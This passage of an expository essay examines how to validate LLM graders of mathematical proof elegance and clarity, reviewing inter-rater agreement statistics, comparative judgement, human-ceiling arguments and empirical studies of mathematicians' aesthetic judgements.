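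Correlations from short lists are noisy. Petrov and colleagues found correlations of only 0.2 to 0.4 between LLMs' accuracy and their ratings on four of the five ProofRank measures, and suggest that these measures capture something other than correctness. That may well be true, but the main comparison had just 13 models. Two unrelated rankings of 13 items have a correlation of at least 0.3, positive or negative, about a third of the time.

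### From pairwise comparisons to a ranking

Absolute ratings mix disagreement about which proofs are better with differences in how graders use the scale. One mathematician's 6 may be another's 8, so they can seem to disagree even if they would rank the proofs in the same order. Comparative judgement avoids this by showing each participant a series of pairs and asking which item is better. A statistical model then combines everyone's choices into one score per item. The method comes from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone and is based on the idea that people are better at comparing two things than at measuring one thing against a fixed standard.

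Sa, Alcock and colleagues (2023), in *Do Mathematicians Agree about Mathematical Beauty?*, used the method on equations and proofs. They liked that it does not require defining beauty in advance, since philosophers disagree about the definition. However, participants may then have different ideas of beauty in mind when they choose.

The statistical model is usually Bradley–Terry, which gives each proof a strength. ProofRank uses the same model to rate LLMs. The odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If proof A beats proof B three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1. If B also beats C at 3 to 1, the model predicts that A beats C at 9 to 1, or 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C. A study can therefore rank twenty proofs without collecting verdicts on all 190 pairs.

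The chain only works if the proofs can be ranked on a single scale from worse to better. Suppose mathematicians prefer proof A to proof B because it is shorter, B to C because its main idea is more surprising, and C to A because it is more general, each time by 3 to 1. The best-fitting strengths are then all equal, as they would be if everyone had flipped coins, so someone who saw only the ratings couldn't tell the two cases apart.

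To check that their scores were more than noise, Sa and colleagues split the participants into two random halves, fitted the model to each half, and calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. The average correlation over 1,000 such splits, called the split-half reliability, was 0.64 for eight proofs, with 31 mathematicians making eight choices each. A ranking based on all the participants should be more reliable than one based on half of them. With the standard correction, 2r/(1 + r), the estimated reliability of the full ranking is about 0.78.

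A split-half reliability of 0.64 describes how consistent the group's ranking is, not how often two mathematicians agree. The ranking can be stable even when individuals often disagree. If each mathematician has a 73% chance of picking the stronger of two proofs, two mathematicians agree only about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). With a few hundred mathematicians, though, both halves of the group would almost certainly prefer the same proof.

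### Agreement on the wrong thing

All the statistics so far measure reliability, which is how consistently repeated judgements give the same verdict. High agreement does not establish validity, which is how well a rating measures the quality it is named after. For example, two graders asked to pick the more elegant proof would have a kappa of 1 if they both always picked the shorter one.

James similarly argues that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, while low agreement may reflect real ambiguity in the material. Asking graders to count the cases in each proof would probably bring LLM graders and experts closer together, but only by replacing elegance with something easier to measure. James recommends reporting separate evidence of validity, such as a comparison with an external reference, though it isn't obvious what that reference would be for elegance.

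### The human ceiling

If experts disagree with one another, no grader can agree with all of them. The human ceiling is the highest agreement with individual experts that any grader could reach. It can be higher than the agreement between two experts, although researchers have often assumed that the two are equal.

Suppose that each pair of proofs has a consensus answer, and that each expert gives this answer with probability p, independently and without ties. Two experts agree if both match the consensus or both miss it, so their agreement is

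A = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p, the probability that an expert gives the consensus answer, yields p = (1 + √(2A − 1))/2, where A is the rate at which two experts agree. If two experts agree 81% of the time, p is about 0.89. A grader that always gave the consensus answer would agree with a single expert about 89% of the time, eight percentage points more often than two experts agree with each other. Its rate is higher because only the expert can depart from the consensus, whereas in a comparison of two experts either one can.

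An LLM grader can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other without having better taste, if it departs from their consensus less often than they do. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time, with ties excluded. If each expert independently matches the consensus with probability p, the 81% figure implies that p is about 89%. A grader that matches the consensus with probability q agrees with an expert at a rate of pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which is higher than 81% if q is higher than p. By this formula, GPT-4 would have matched the consensus in about 94% of cases.

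Simulations show the same effect. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, created two artificial annotators who labelled items at random according to the same probabilities, and trained a simple model on their labels. The annotators' average kappa with each other was about 0.16, while the model's average kappa with them was about 0.35. The model's kappa was higher because it always gave the more likely label, which the annotators sometimes didn't. However, the model could fall below the annotators when it lacked information they were using. An LLM grader that misses what experts see in a proof could likewise agree with them less than they agree with each other.

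The 89% figure is optimistic because it rests on the assumption that every pair of proofs is equally hard to judge. Suppose instead that experts always agree on 62% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 38%, where the proofs are about equally good. They would still agree 81% of the time (62% plus half of 38%). But no grader can predict a random choice, so even the best one would agree with an expert only 81% of the time. Other mixtures of easy and hard pairs would put the ceiling between 81% and 89%. Researchers could narrow this range by having several experts grade the same pairs and checking whether the disagreements cluster on a few of them. If experts disagree because they have different but equally defensible tastes, there may be no single consensus for a grader to match.

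This affects how to read claims that a model grades as well as an expert. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, graders marked whether answers met rubric criteria. The two best LLM graders had kappas of about 0.60 with the experts, compared with 0.59 between two experts. Under the same assumptions as before, the ceiling for an LLM grader's kappa with the experts is roughly the square root of 0.59, or 0.77. So the LLM graders may have had plenty of room to improve.

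Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, derive a more general limit. If annotators tend to be right on the same items, their average accuracy is at most the square root of their average agreement. For 81% agreement the limit is 90%, close to the 89% above. If a model agrees with the annotators' combined answer more often than this limit, they conclude that it is more accurate than the average annotator. This conclusion also requires that, when the combined answer is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one. That assumption fails if people and the model tend to make the same mistakes. The argument also assumes that a right answer exists, even if nobody can observe it.

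### Tests for replacing a person with a model

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a rule for deciding whether an LLM grader is good enough to use in place of a person. They recommend at least three human annotators and say that 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

The test leaves out one human at a time. For each item, it compares how well the LLM and the left-out human each agree with the remaining humans. Whichever agrees better gets a point, and both get one if they tie. L and H are the fractions of items on which the LLM and the human get a point. The LLM beats that human if L is significantly greater than H − ε, where ε is an allowance for the LLM being cheaper. The LLM passes the test if it beats at least half of the humans, after a statistical correction for multiple comparisons.

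The recommended ε is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. Suppose three mathematicians and an LLM grader compare 100 pairs of proofs. When the first mathematician is left out, the LLM agrees with the other two better than the first mathematician does on 15 pairs, worse on 20, and equally well on 65. Then L is 0.80 and H is 0.85. The LLM did slightly worse, but 0.80 is significantly above 0.85 − 0.2, so it beats this mathematician. It passes if it also beats at least one of the other two.

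An LLM can therefore pass even if it is somewhat worse than the experts it replaces. The allowance, ε, is largest for experts because their time costs the most. Calderon and colleagues found that LLMs passed on nearly all of their ten datasets when ε was above 0.3 and failed on nearly all of them when it was below 0.05.

None of the six LLMs tested (GPT-4o and its contemporaries) passed on MT-Bench, even with ε at 0.2. In an earlier comparison on the same benchmark, GPT-4 had seemed to agree with people more than people agreed with each other. That comparison left out ties, while this one kept them as a third possible answer, which probably explains part of the difference.

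Calderon and colleagues also prove that, when graders choose between fixed options, no grader can do better on their test than one that always gives the annotators' majority answer. This is essentially the consensus grader used to calculate the human ceiling.

The test works best when the same people grade every item, which is demanding when each item is a pair of proofs. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need the same graders throughout. It draws three human answers for each item, replaces one with the LLM's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. By default, the LLM passes if disagreement (1 minus alpha) grows by less than 10%, with repeated resampling to allow for chance. For example, if three experts have an alpha of 0.60, the panel that includes the LLM must have an alpha above 0.56.

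About 100 items were often enough for the test. On a set of images with known correct labels, 8 of the 9 LLM set-ups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Across 20 datasets, LLMs passed in 71 of 201 cases with the default prompt. The outcome depended mainly on the task, so an LLM grader that passed for clarity would need a separate test for elegance.

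Neither test works well for a question on which people hardly agree. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, an LLM that answered at random began to pass once the humans' alpha fell below 0.1, so they recommend an alpha of at least 0.2 before running the test. They also acknowledge that any test based on human answers has trouble with biases that the model shares with the humans. If mathematicians and an LLM grader both favoured short proofs when asked about elegance, the grader could pass either test without measuring elegance.

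## How far mathematicians agree with one another

If two experts disagree about which proof is better, an LLM grader has to disagree with one of them. Many mathematicians, including Hardy and Erdős according to Sa and colleagues, have assumed that such disagreements are rare. The experimental results seem to conflict. Mathematicians gave one admired proof very different scores, but groups of mathematicians ranked lists of equations and proofs in similar orders.

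### Scores for theorems and for one admired proof

In autumn 1988 *The Mathematical Intelligencer*, a magazine for mathematicians, asked its readers to score 24 theorems for beauty from 0 to 10, and 68 did. Wells (1990), in *Are these the most beautiful?*, concluded that the idea of general agreement was "at best grossly oversimplified". Readers gave high scores to Euler's identity, e^(iπ) + 1 = 0, and to the theorem that there are infinitely many primes, but not to some other highly regarded theorems. Some theorems scored badly because they had no simple proof, and others because readers found them too easy.

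Wells called his own survey small and crude. Johnson and Steinerberger (2019) cite it in *Intuitions about Mathematical Beauty* as evidence of reasonable agreement about which theorems are the most beautiful. The survey can be read as showing either agreement or disagreement, because respondents can differ widely in their scores for every theorem while the same few theorems still have the highest averages.

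In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) asked 112 mathematicians at American universities to rate a single proof from Aigner and Ziegler's version of Erdős's Book. The proof establishes the Sylvester–Gallai theorem: if finitely many points in the plane do not all lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them.

The proof starts with a line ℓ through at least two of the points, and another of the points, P, not on ℓ, chosen so that the distance between P and ℓ is as small as possible. If ℓ contained three of the points, at least two of them, A and B, would lie on the same side of Q, the spot on ℓ nearest to P, with A nearer to Q or at Q itself. But then A would be closer to the line through P and B than P is to ℓ, which contradicts the choice of P and ℓ. So ℓ contains exactly two of the points.

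The mathematicians rated how accurately each of twenty adjectives described the proof. Four of these, "ingenious", "inspired", "profound" and "striking", made up an aesthetics score from 4 to 20. The score was below the midpoint of 12 for 60.4% of the mathematicians and above it for 31.5%, although Aigner and Ziegler had called the proof "simply the best".

The wide spread of scores shows that the mathematicians disagreed about the proof. A majority below the midpoint would not show this by itself, since everyone could have given the proof a 9. Statistically grouping similar answers produced three camps. The largest, with 51 people, rated the proof high for aesthetics, precision and usefulness. Another 25 found it useful but neither beautiful nor precise, and the other 36 rated it low on everything, especially aesthetics. Neither research area nor career stage predicted a person's ratings,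 and Inglis and Aberdein say they have no good hypothesis about what does.

People who gave a high rating for one of the four aesthetic words tended to give high ratings for the others too, so careless answering probably doesn't explain the spread. The choice of words may have lowered the scores, because the four didn't include "elegant" or "beautiful". A reader could find a short argument about distances very elegant without calling it profound.

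### The effect of naming the source

If mathematicians disagree this much, it is odd that so many believe they agree. The physicist Paul Dirac, for example, thought mathematical beauty was the same in all countries and periods. In *Are Aesthetic Judgements Purely Aesthetic?*, Inglis and Aberdein suspected that conformity explains this belief. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people often misjudged the length of a line after hearing others give the same wrong answer. Mathematicians may similarly adjust their taste to match their colleagues', and an anonymous online survey would not detect this.

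An experiment reported in 2020 asked 203 mathematicians in Britain and the United States to rate the same proof of the Sylvester–Gallai theorem, and 194 of them could be included in the analysis. A random half also saw a note in brackets that the proof came from *Proofs from THE BOOK*. Pure mathematicians gave the proof an average aesthetics score of 12.69 with the note and 10.55 without it, a difference of 2.15 (95% interval 0.71 to 3.58). Applied mathematicians and statisticians showed no detectable difference, with averages of 10.43 with the note and 10.81 without it.

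This is probably because Erdős worked mainly in pure mathematics, so applied mathematicians are less likely to know about his Book. The line had no detectable effect on ratings for intricacy, precision or usefulness, so it probably didn't make the proof look better in general. The evidence that the two groups differ is fairly weak, though (p = 0.032).

Opinions again varied widely. The standard deviation of the pure mathematicians' scores, calculated from the published test statistics, was about 4 points, compared with 4.9 for scores spread evenly over the whole scale from 4 to 20. Naming the source moved the average by about half a standard deviation, and most of the disagreement remained.

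*Judgments of mathematical beauty are resistant to revision through external opinion* (Zhang and Zeki, 2022) reports a less obvious social effect among 100 people who had majored in mathematics or statistics, with an average age of 23. Each participant scored 60 equations for beauty from 0 to 10. After scoring each equation, they saw what they believed was the average expert rating and scored it again. A computer had generated the expert ratings so that half matched the participant's own score and the rest were 2 or 3 points away.

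People changed their scores by an average of 0.56 points when the experts seemed to disagree with them and by 0.28 points when the experts seemed to agree. The fake ratings therefore had a clear but small effect. This is consistent with the experiment with the Book, because Zhang and Zeki's participants had just committed to a score and knew the study was about whether they would change it, whereas the pure mathematicians saw the source before forming an opinion. Experts who provide a standard for LLM graders should therefore see the proofs without names or sources.

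### Rankings of equations, proofs and artworks

Sa and colleagues found much more agreement by asking people to compare equations. They took every third equation from a list of 60 that the neuroscientist Semir Zeki's team had compiled for a brain-scanning study. They showed random pairs of these 20 equations to 24 British mathematicians, 24 Chinese mathematicians and 81 British mathematics undergraduates. Each participant saw 20 pairs and chose the more beautiful equation in each. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each group's choices and checked split-half reliability with random subgroups of 12 people.

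| Group | Split-half reliability | Correlation with British mathematicians' scores |
|---|---|---|
| British mathematicians | 0.72 | – |
| Chinese mathematicians | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| British undergraduates | 0.70 | 0.78 |

All three groups ranked Euler's identity first, and both groups of mathematicians ranked the second Bianchi identity, a formula about curvature, last. Some rankings differed widely between groups. For example, the British mathematicians ranked the fact that the derivative of eˣ is eˣ fifth, while the Chinese mathematicians ranked it sixteenth.

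Shorter equations tended to score higher. Among the British mathematicians, ten extra characters lowered an equation's score by 0.89, nearly a quarter of the whole range. Length was not the only influence, because all three groups preferred the general equation a² + b² = c² to 3² + 4² = 5², though both have eight characters. The gap between the two equations' scores among the British mathematicians implies that about three quarters of them would choose the general one.

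The same researchers also had 31 British mathematicians compare eight proofs, five from Aigner and Ziegler and the rest from two other collections of attractive mathematics. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes ranked highest, and an algebraic proof of an inequality about polynomials ranked lowest. The split-half reliability was 0.64, slightly lower than for equations. However, nearly every choice was between proofs of different theorems, so a mathematician who chose Euclid's proof may have done so partly because they preferred the theorem.

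In *The role of expertise in the aesthetic evaluation of mathematical equations*, Hayn-Leichsenring, Vartanian and Chatterjee (2021) asked twenty people who had or were studying for a mathematics degree, and twenty other students, to sort 64 equations on cards into nine piles from "extremely unaesthetic" to "extremely aesthetic". The researchers fixed the size of each pile, with 3 cards at each end and 14 in the middle. They measured agreement with Cronbach's alpha, which estimates how reliable a group's average is. Alpha was 0.84 for the mathematics group and 0.60 for the others, so training in mathematics seems to bring people's tastes closer together.

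Johnson and Steinerberger asked people how similar four short arguments, including the pairing proof of the sum formula, were to each of four landscape paintings. If people experience an argument in the same way, they should tend to match it to the same painting. The 232 usable participants, recruited online, did so more often than expected by chance. For the argument with the most agreement, 37% chose the same painting, compared with 25% expected by chance. Another 226 people matched the same arguments to clips of classical piano music and agreed less.

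It is doubtful how much of this concerns beauty. In a pilot study, some participants matched a painting that included a group of bears to an argument about a group of friends. The researchers replaced that painting, but other superficial cues may have remained. Only eight professional mathematicians took part, and the correlation between their ranking of the matches and that of the online participants was 0.32, which was not statistically significant. These results hardly support the claim in an early report of the work, *The Universal Aesthetics of Mathematics* (Johnson and Steinerberger, 2017), that the aesthetic qualities people recognise in arguments "seem to be universal".

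### From groups to individuals

The split-half reliabilities and alphas describe averages over many people, not agreement between any two of them. If the average correlation between two people's ratings is r, the reliability of the average of k people is

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With k = 2, this is the split-half correction. Solving for r gives r = R / (k − (k − 1)R), so one can use the published figures to estimate how closely two individuals agree.

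| Task | People | Reliability of their average | Implied correlation between two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics students sort equations (Hayn-Leichsenring and colleagues) | 20 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| Other students sort the same equations | 20 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| People with mathematics training score equations (Zhang and Zeki) | 100 | 0.967 | 0.23 |
| Online participants match arguments to paintings (Johnson and Steinerberger) | 232 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
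| Online participants match arguments to music | 226 | 0.72 | 0.01 |

Zhang and Zeki describe their 0.967 as a very high level of agreement, which is true of the average of 100 people's ratings. The correlation between two individuals' ratings is about 0.23. If ratings are roughly bell-shaped, two people whose ratings have a correlation of r put a random pair of items in the same order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. For r = 0.21, that is 57%, compared with 50% by chance.

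The scores that Sa and colleagues published for their eight proofs allow a similar estimate for professional mathematicians. The scores range from 1.13 for Euclid's proof to −0.83 for the proof of the inequality. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap of 1.96 implies that 88% of mathematicians would prefer Euclid's proof, so two random mathematicians would agree on that pair 78% of the time (0.88² + 0.12²). Most pairs have much closer scores, and the average probability that two mathematicians agree is about 58% over all 28 pairs.

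The same scores also give a rough upper limit on how often a grader could agree with an individual mathematician. A grader that always picked the group's favourite would do so on about 68% of the pairs. This figure is probably slightly too high, because chance variation in a small sample tends to exaggerate the gaps between scores. Zhang and Zeki's data give a similar figure. The average correlation between one person's ratings and the mean of everyone else's was 0.51, which corresponds to putting 67% of pairs in the same order.

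Individual mathematicians also rate the same equations differently on different occasions. In the brain-scanning study by Zeki and colleagues, 15 mathematicians rated 60 equations and rated them again two or three weeks later, inside the scanner. Sa and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.612 between the two sets of ratings. Part of the inconsistency is an artefact of the different scales. According to *The Biological Basis of Mathematical Beauty*, a later paper on the same data, the first scale ran from −5 to +5, while the one in the scanner had only three values. Sorting bell-shaped ratings into three equal groups would reduce even a perfect correlation to about 0.89, so the mathematicians' real consistency may have been nearer 0.7.

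A correlation between 0.6 and 0.7 means that a person who judges equations twice puts a random pair in the same order a little over 70% of the time. Two different people agree less often, 57% to 59% of the time. These figures come from different groups of people and different tasks, but they suggest that inconsistency explains only some of the disagreement, and that much of the rest comes from lasting differences in taste.

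### Different standards or different tastes

Sa and colleagues propose that mathematicians may have different absolute standards but still agree about which of two proofs is more beautiful. This could reconcile the two kinds of study, since mathematicians' scores for a single proof would vary widely even though they would agree when comparing proofs.

This is plausible, and it is a good reason to prefer pairwise comparisons. The two kinds of study don't contradict each other, since people who rate only one proof can't show that they would put several in the same order, and comparisons alone don't reveal whether people are equally strict. The authors did not directly test whether different standards account for most of the disagreement, but some of the published data are relevant.

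Differences in strictness could explain part of the split into three camps in the study of the Sylvester–Gallai proof. The 36 mathematicians who rated the proof low on everything may simply have been strict. But the 25 who found it useful and not beautiful were not strict in general, so they must have differed from the admirers in some other way, such as a higher standard for beauty alone or a different taste.

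The card-sorting experiment is a better test because Hayn-Leichsenring and colleagues fixed the size of each pile, so all participants had to be equally strict. The implied correlation between two mathematics students was still only 0.21. In Zhang and Zeki's data, the figure of 0.23 counts differences in strictness as disagreement. The correlation of 0.51 between one person and the rest is unaffected by those differences and gives an estimate of about 0.27. Removing differences in strictness therefore raises agreement only slightly.

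Disagreement about equations probably arises mostly because people rank them differently, and only a little because they apply different standards. Sa and colleagues did find a shared ranking, but it describes the group as a whole, and individuals often depart from it. This evidence comes mainly from students, and the pattern might differ for professional mathematicians rating proofs. Researchers could test this by asking the same mathematicians both to rate and to compare the same proofs. Sa and colleagues recommend comparing the two methods directly.

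### Fame, understanding and criteria

Some of the agreement may come from familiarity, since people tend to like things they have seen often (the mere-exposure effect). In the card-sorting experiment, the number of mathematics students who already knew an equation correlated at 0.79 with its average position in their ranking. Sa and colleagues did not measure familiarity, and they acknowledge that it could explain why undergraduates and mathematicians agree.

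They name Euler's identity, Pythagoras's theorem and Fermat's last theorem as famous examples among their equations. Without these three, the correlation recalculated from the published scores falls from 0.85 to 0.74 between British and Chinese mathematicians, and from 0.78 to 0.69 between British mathematicians and undergraduates. These three equations therefore don't account for most of the agreement. However, many of the others are standard material in some courses and not in others, so familiarity may still matter a lot. Teachers and textbook authors may also show students the beautiful equations more often, in which case those equations would be famous because they are beautiful.

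Zhang and Zeki found a correlation of 0.60 between how well people said they understood an equation and how beautiful they found it. For proofs, *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?* (Kinnear and Inglis, 2025) found a moderate association between undergraduates' aesthetic ratings of a proof and how well they believed they had understood it. Because understanding is hard to separate from familiarity, two experts may disagree about a proof because only one of them works in the relevant field. If so, experts from the same field should agree more than the general samples in these studies. The two studies of the Sylvester–Gallai proof found no overall difference between the aesthetics scores of pure and applied mathematicians, but that proof needs little specialist knowledge.

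Agreement was only slightly lower for proofs than for equations, even though equations are short and people can judge them partly by their appearance. Split-half reliability was about 0.72 for equations and 0.64 for proofs. The numbers of items and choices also differed, so this gap may not mean much.

In *What is mathematical beauty?*, a doctoral thesis based on several such experiments, Sa (2024) concludes that mathematicians and undergraduates generally agree about which objects are beautiful but seem to disagree about what makes them so. The 20 mathematics students in the card-sorting experiment also differed in the criteria they reported using. Given a list of possible criteria, 17 said they had used simplicity and 14 said meaning, but they split more evenly on balance, complexity, symmetry, form and composition, with between 8 and 12 students choosing each.

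Experts seem to agree more when they choose the more beautiful item than when they explain what makes something beautiful. This complicates writing a rubric for elegance, because an LLM grader following a detailed rubric has to apply the criteria on which experts disagree. If those criteria come from one mathematician, other mathematicians might reject the grader's verdicts.

### Nine proofs of one proposition

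An LLM grader usually has to compare several proofs of the same theorem, but very few studies have asked mathematicians to do this. Wells used theorems, most of the later studies used equations, and Sa and colleagues used proofs of different results. Sa and colleagues mention an early study by Tommy Dreyfus and Theodore Eisenberg, who found that undergraduates could not tell elegant solutions to problems from ordinary ones. But Dreyfus and Eisenberg decided themselves which solutions were elegant, so the students may have had different taste.

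The study closest to a grader's task concerns explanation, which is the first half of insight as defined here. In *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021) asked 38 mathematicians at the University of Auckland and Rutgers University to compare nine arguments for the proposition that if x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2, then x = 1 or x = 4. All nine came from Philip Ording's book *99 Variations on a Proof*. Each participant chose 20 times which argument best explained why the proposition holds. They were told not to consider how a particular audience might receive an argument.

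Agreement was very high by the standards of this literature. Split-half reliability was 0.88 at Auckland, 0.91 at Rutgers and 0.95 for all participants combined, and the two universities' scores correlated at 0.91. Fame can hardly explain this agreement, since nobody admires this proposition. The mathematicians had no trouble comparing explanations of an unremarkable result, although Lange has argued that it makes no sense to ask why such a result holds, as distinct from asking for a proof.

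| Argument | Score |
|---|---|
| Short narrative that rearranges and factorises the equation | 1.52 |
| One line that states the factorisation | 1.23 |
| Substitution of y + 1 for x | 1.01 |
| Proof by contradiction | 0.78 |
| Proof that any other x fails to satisfy the equation | 0.56 |
| The first argument again, in two columns with every step justified | −0.18 |
| Taylor series, a tool from calculus | −0.25 |
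| Picture that reshapes a cube into a box | −1.97 |
| Computer calculation that finds roots very close to 1 and 4 | −2.70 |

The narrative proof and the two-column proof use the same algebra: they take everything to one side, split 9x into 5x + 4x, and factorise the result as (x² − 5x + 4)(x − 1) = 0. The two-column version differs only in spelling out more of the steps. Yet judging by the gap between their scores, about 85% of mathematicians would choose the narrative as the better explanation. Mejía Ramos and colleagues suspect that the extra detail hinders experts. The instructions asked about the reasons for the result, but the participants were apparently also rating readability. If so, an LLM grader that perfectly separated insight from readability would disagree with them.

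In this study, the picture came second to last and the proof by contradiction did fairly well, although philosophers often use pictures as examples of explanatory proofs and have traditionally doubted that proofs by contradiction explain anything. Mejía Ramos and colleagues point out that one example of each is too few to generalise from. They add that if a proof's explanatory value depends on the reader's understanding, mathematicians should agree less about harder proofs and proofs on more specialised topics, but they leave this for future research to test.

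These figures depend heavily on which arguments are included. The picture and the computer calculation rank far below the others, and the researchers say it is debatable whether either is a proof. Two mathematicians would agree on about 71% of all the pairs, estimated by the same method as for the eight proofs. Without those two arguments, they would agree on about 59%, almost the same as for beauty in the other study, and the human ceiling would fall from about 78% to 68%.

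Most of the apparent agreement about explanation therefore comes from recognising the two weakest arguments, the picture and the computer calculation. An LLM grader that always ranked these two below the other seven and guessed on every other pair would agree with an individual mathematician about 67% of the time.

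## What can stand in for a missing ground truth

Researchers can test how well an LLM grader recognises correct proofs by giving it proofs whose correctness they already know and counting its mistakes. The known verdicts are the ground truth, meaning correct answers fixed independently of the graders. No such list exists for elegance, and a sceptic could argue from this that nobody can test a grader of elegance at all:

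1. A grader deserves trust only if people can check its verdicts.
2. Checking a verdict requires a correct answer to compare it with.
3. Questions about which proof is more elegant have no correct answers.
4. Therefore nobody can show that a grader of elegance deserves trust.

The argument is about validity, since a test of reliability only requires asking the grader the same question again.

If the argument is sound, it also applies to human referees and prize committees. A sceptic may accept that, but someone who trusts experts' taste and distrusts a model's needs a further reason for treating them differently.

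### Facts, preferences and settled judgements

A realist about mathematical beauty rejects the third premise, holding that elegance is a property of the proof and that training lets people detect it. Breitenbach and Rizza, in *Introduction to Special Issue on Aesthetics in Mathematics*, quote Henri Poincaré, who called mathematical beauty a "real aesthetic feeling that all true mathematicians recognise". They also describe attempts to define the property. In one such attempt, Manya Raman-Sundström and Lars-Daniel Öhman connect beauty with how well a proof fits its theorem, for example whether it uses the same terms as the theorem and tools of the right power.

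Even if the realist is right, trained people are the only known detectors of elegance, so a test of an LLM grader still has to compare it with people. Realism mainly changes how to interpret their disagreements, which would count as measurement errors. Training does seem to bring tastes closer together, as a realist would expect. But two people with mathematical training rank a random pair of equations the same way less than 60% of the time, which would make them rather poor detectors.

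A non-realist accepts the third premise and rejects the second. On this view, elegance is only a matter of preference, but preferences are facts about people, and a grader can try to predict them. Similarly, a cinema chain can check a forecast of which film will sell more tickets without deciding which film is better. The drawback is that a grader can only be accurate about a particular group of people, and it can never be right when all of them disagree with it.

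It also matters what the preferences are about. Blåsjö starts from the mathematician's experience, and so, in a way, does the philosopher Cain Todd. According to Breitenbach and Rizza, Todd argues that people who praise a proof's beauty are expressing feelings such as fluency, the ease of performing a mental task. If so, "elegant" partly means "easy for me to follow", and testing whether readers understood a proof would reveal something about its elegance. Adam Rieger holds that mathematicians mean their aesthetic words literally, not as disguised claims about, say, how fruitful a method is. If he is right, a test of understanding or fruitfulness measures something other than elegance.

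An intermediate view is that a community's settled judgement is the standard. Only usage makes a spelling correct, yet individuals can still misspell words. Similarly, a mathematician could misjudge a proof if the field settles on a different judgement after years of teaching and rewriting. This is close to Tao's idea of a field finding the right proof of a theorem after the first one. But a new AI proof has no settled judgement yet, and the model has probably read the judgement of a famous old proof in its training text.

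The three views differ most when an LLM grader contradicts the experts. A realist can say the grader may have noticed something the experts missed, while a non-realist has to say it predicted their preferences badly. On the third view, whether the grader was right may depend on what the field thinks in twenty years. The non-realist view assumes the least and is enough to allow testing, but passing such a test shows only that a grader can predict mathematicians' preferences.

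### The majority of an expert panel

The obvious substitute for a correct answer is a panel vote, which measures the most common preference among people like those on the panel. Suppose 70% of mathematicians would call the first of two proofs more elegant, which is roughly the average majority in the comparison of eight proofs from different theorems. A panel of nine would then choose that proof about 90% of the time. If only 55% of mathematicians preferred it, the panel would choose it 62% of the time. Two such panels would disagree 47% of the time, so an LLM grader that disagreed with one panel might have agreed with another.

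Voting also cancels only independent errors. If most mathematicians overrate famous proofs, a larger panel will just overrate them more consistently.

He, Shan and colleagues (*When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, 2026) coined the term "ground-truth illusion" for treating a combination of conflicting ratings as the correct answer. They re-examined human ratings of code summaries, messages that describe changes to code, and the readability of code. Six people who rated how well a message explained the reason for a change all gave the same score to only 21% of the messages. Nine students' ratings of readability had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.23. None of these ratings were of proofs, but 0.23 is about as low as the estimated correlation between two people's ratings of the beauty of equations.

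Studies often compare the model with the panel's median rating but compare the people with one another. This makes the model look better, because the median is less noisy than any individual's ratings. He and colleagues instead held out one person at a time and compared that person with the median of the others. In this fairer comparison, the best LLM grader from each of the three original studies did worse overall than a person.

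Selecting items on which certain people disagree guarantees that those people will look inconsistent. GPT-4-turbo seemed to do better than people at judging the content of the most disputed code summaries, but when the researchers put a held-out human in the model's place, the human showed the same apparent advantage. A claim that an LLM grader beats mathematicians on the hardest pairs of proofs would need the same check, with a held-out mathematician in the grader's place.

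### Noise and different readers

Some disagreement on a panel is noise. For example, a tired expert might misread a step, or pick at random between two proofs of similar merit, and would answer differently next week. Averaging over more people or more occasions reduces this noise. Other disagreement remains no matter how many people take part, because readers need different things from a proof.

Suppose 100 number theorists and 100 first-year students compare two proofs of Fermat's two-squares theorem for clarity. Eighty of the number theorists choose the proof with Gaussian integers, and eighty of the students choose the windmill proof. The combined vote is 100 to 100, as if people had chosen at random, although each group has a strong preference. A grader given the intended reader could match 80% of the people in each group. Without that information, it would match half of the 200 people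 whichever proof it chose.

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found an extreme case of an LLM grader's agreement with humans depending on which humans did the rating. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the same 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The largest LLM grader tested had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers.

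The crowdworkers weren't answering at random, since one crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four. The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the model did, so the model wasn't the problem either. For coherence, the correlation between the two panels was 0.04. Applying the standard correction for noise, which divides by the square root of the product of the panels' reliabilities, √(0.79 × 0.83), raises it only to 0.05. The experts' ratings depended noticeably on which program had written the summary, whereas the crowd's depended more on which article it summarised.

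Narayanan does not identify the cause. The experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's scores before the second, so the panels differed in procedure as well as expertise. The result shows that the two panels' ratings are not interchangeable, but it does not show which panel was right.

The gap between students and mathematicians is probably much smaller for beauty, at least for equations, where the two groups' scores had a correlation of 0.78. Clarity is more worrying because it depends on the reader by definition. The mathematicians who compared nine arguments for one proposition preferred a short narrative to a version that justified every step, but beginners might well prefer the more detailed version. A panel that grades clarity should consist of the intended readers, and the LLM grader's prompt should identify them.

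### When both answers are defensible

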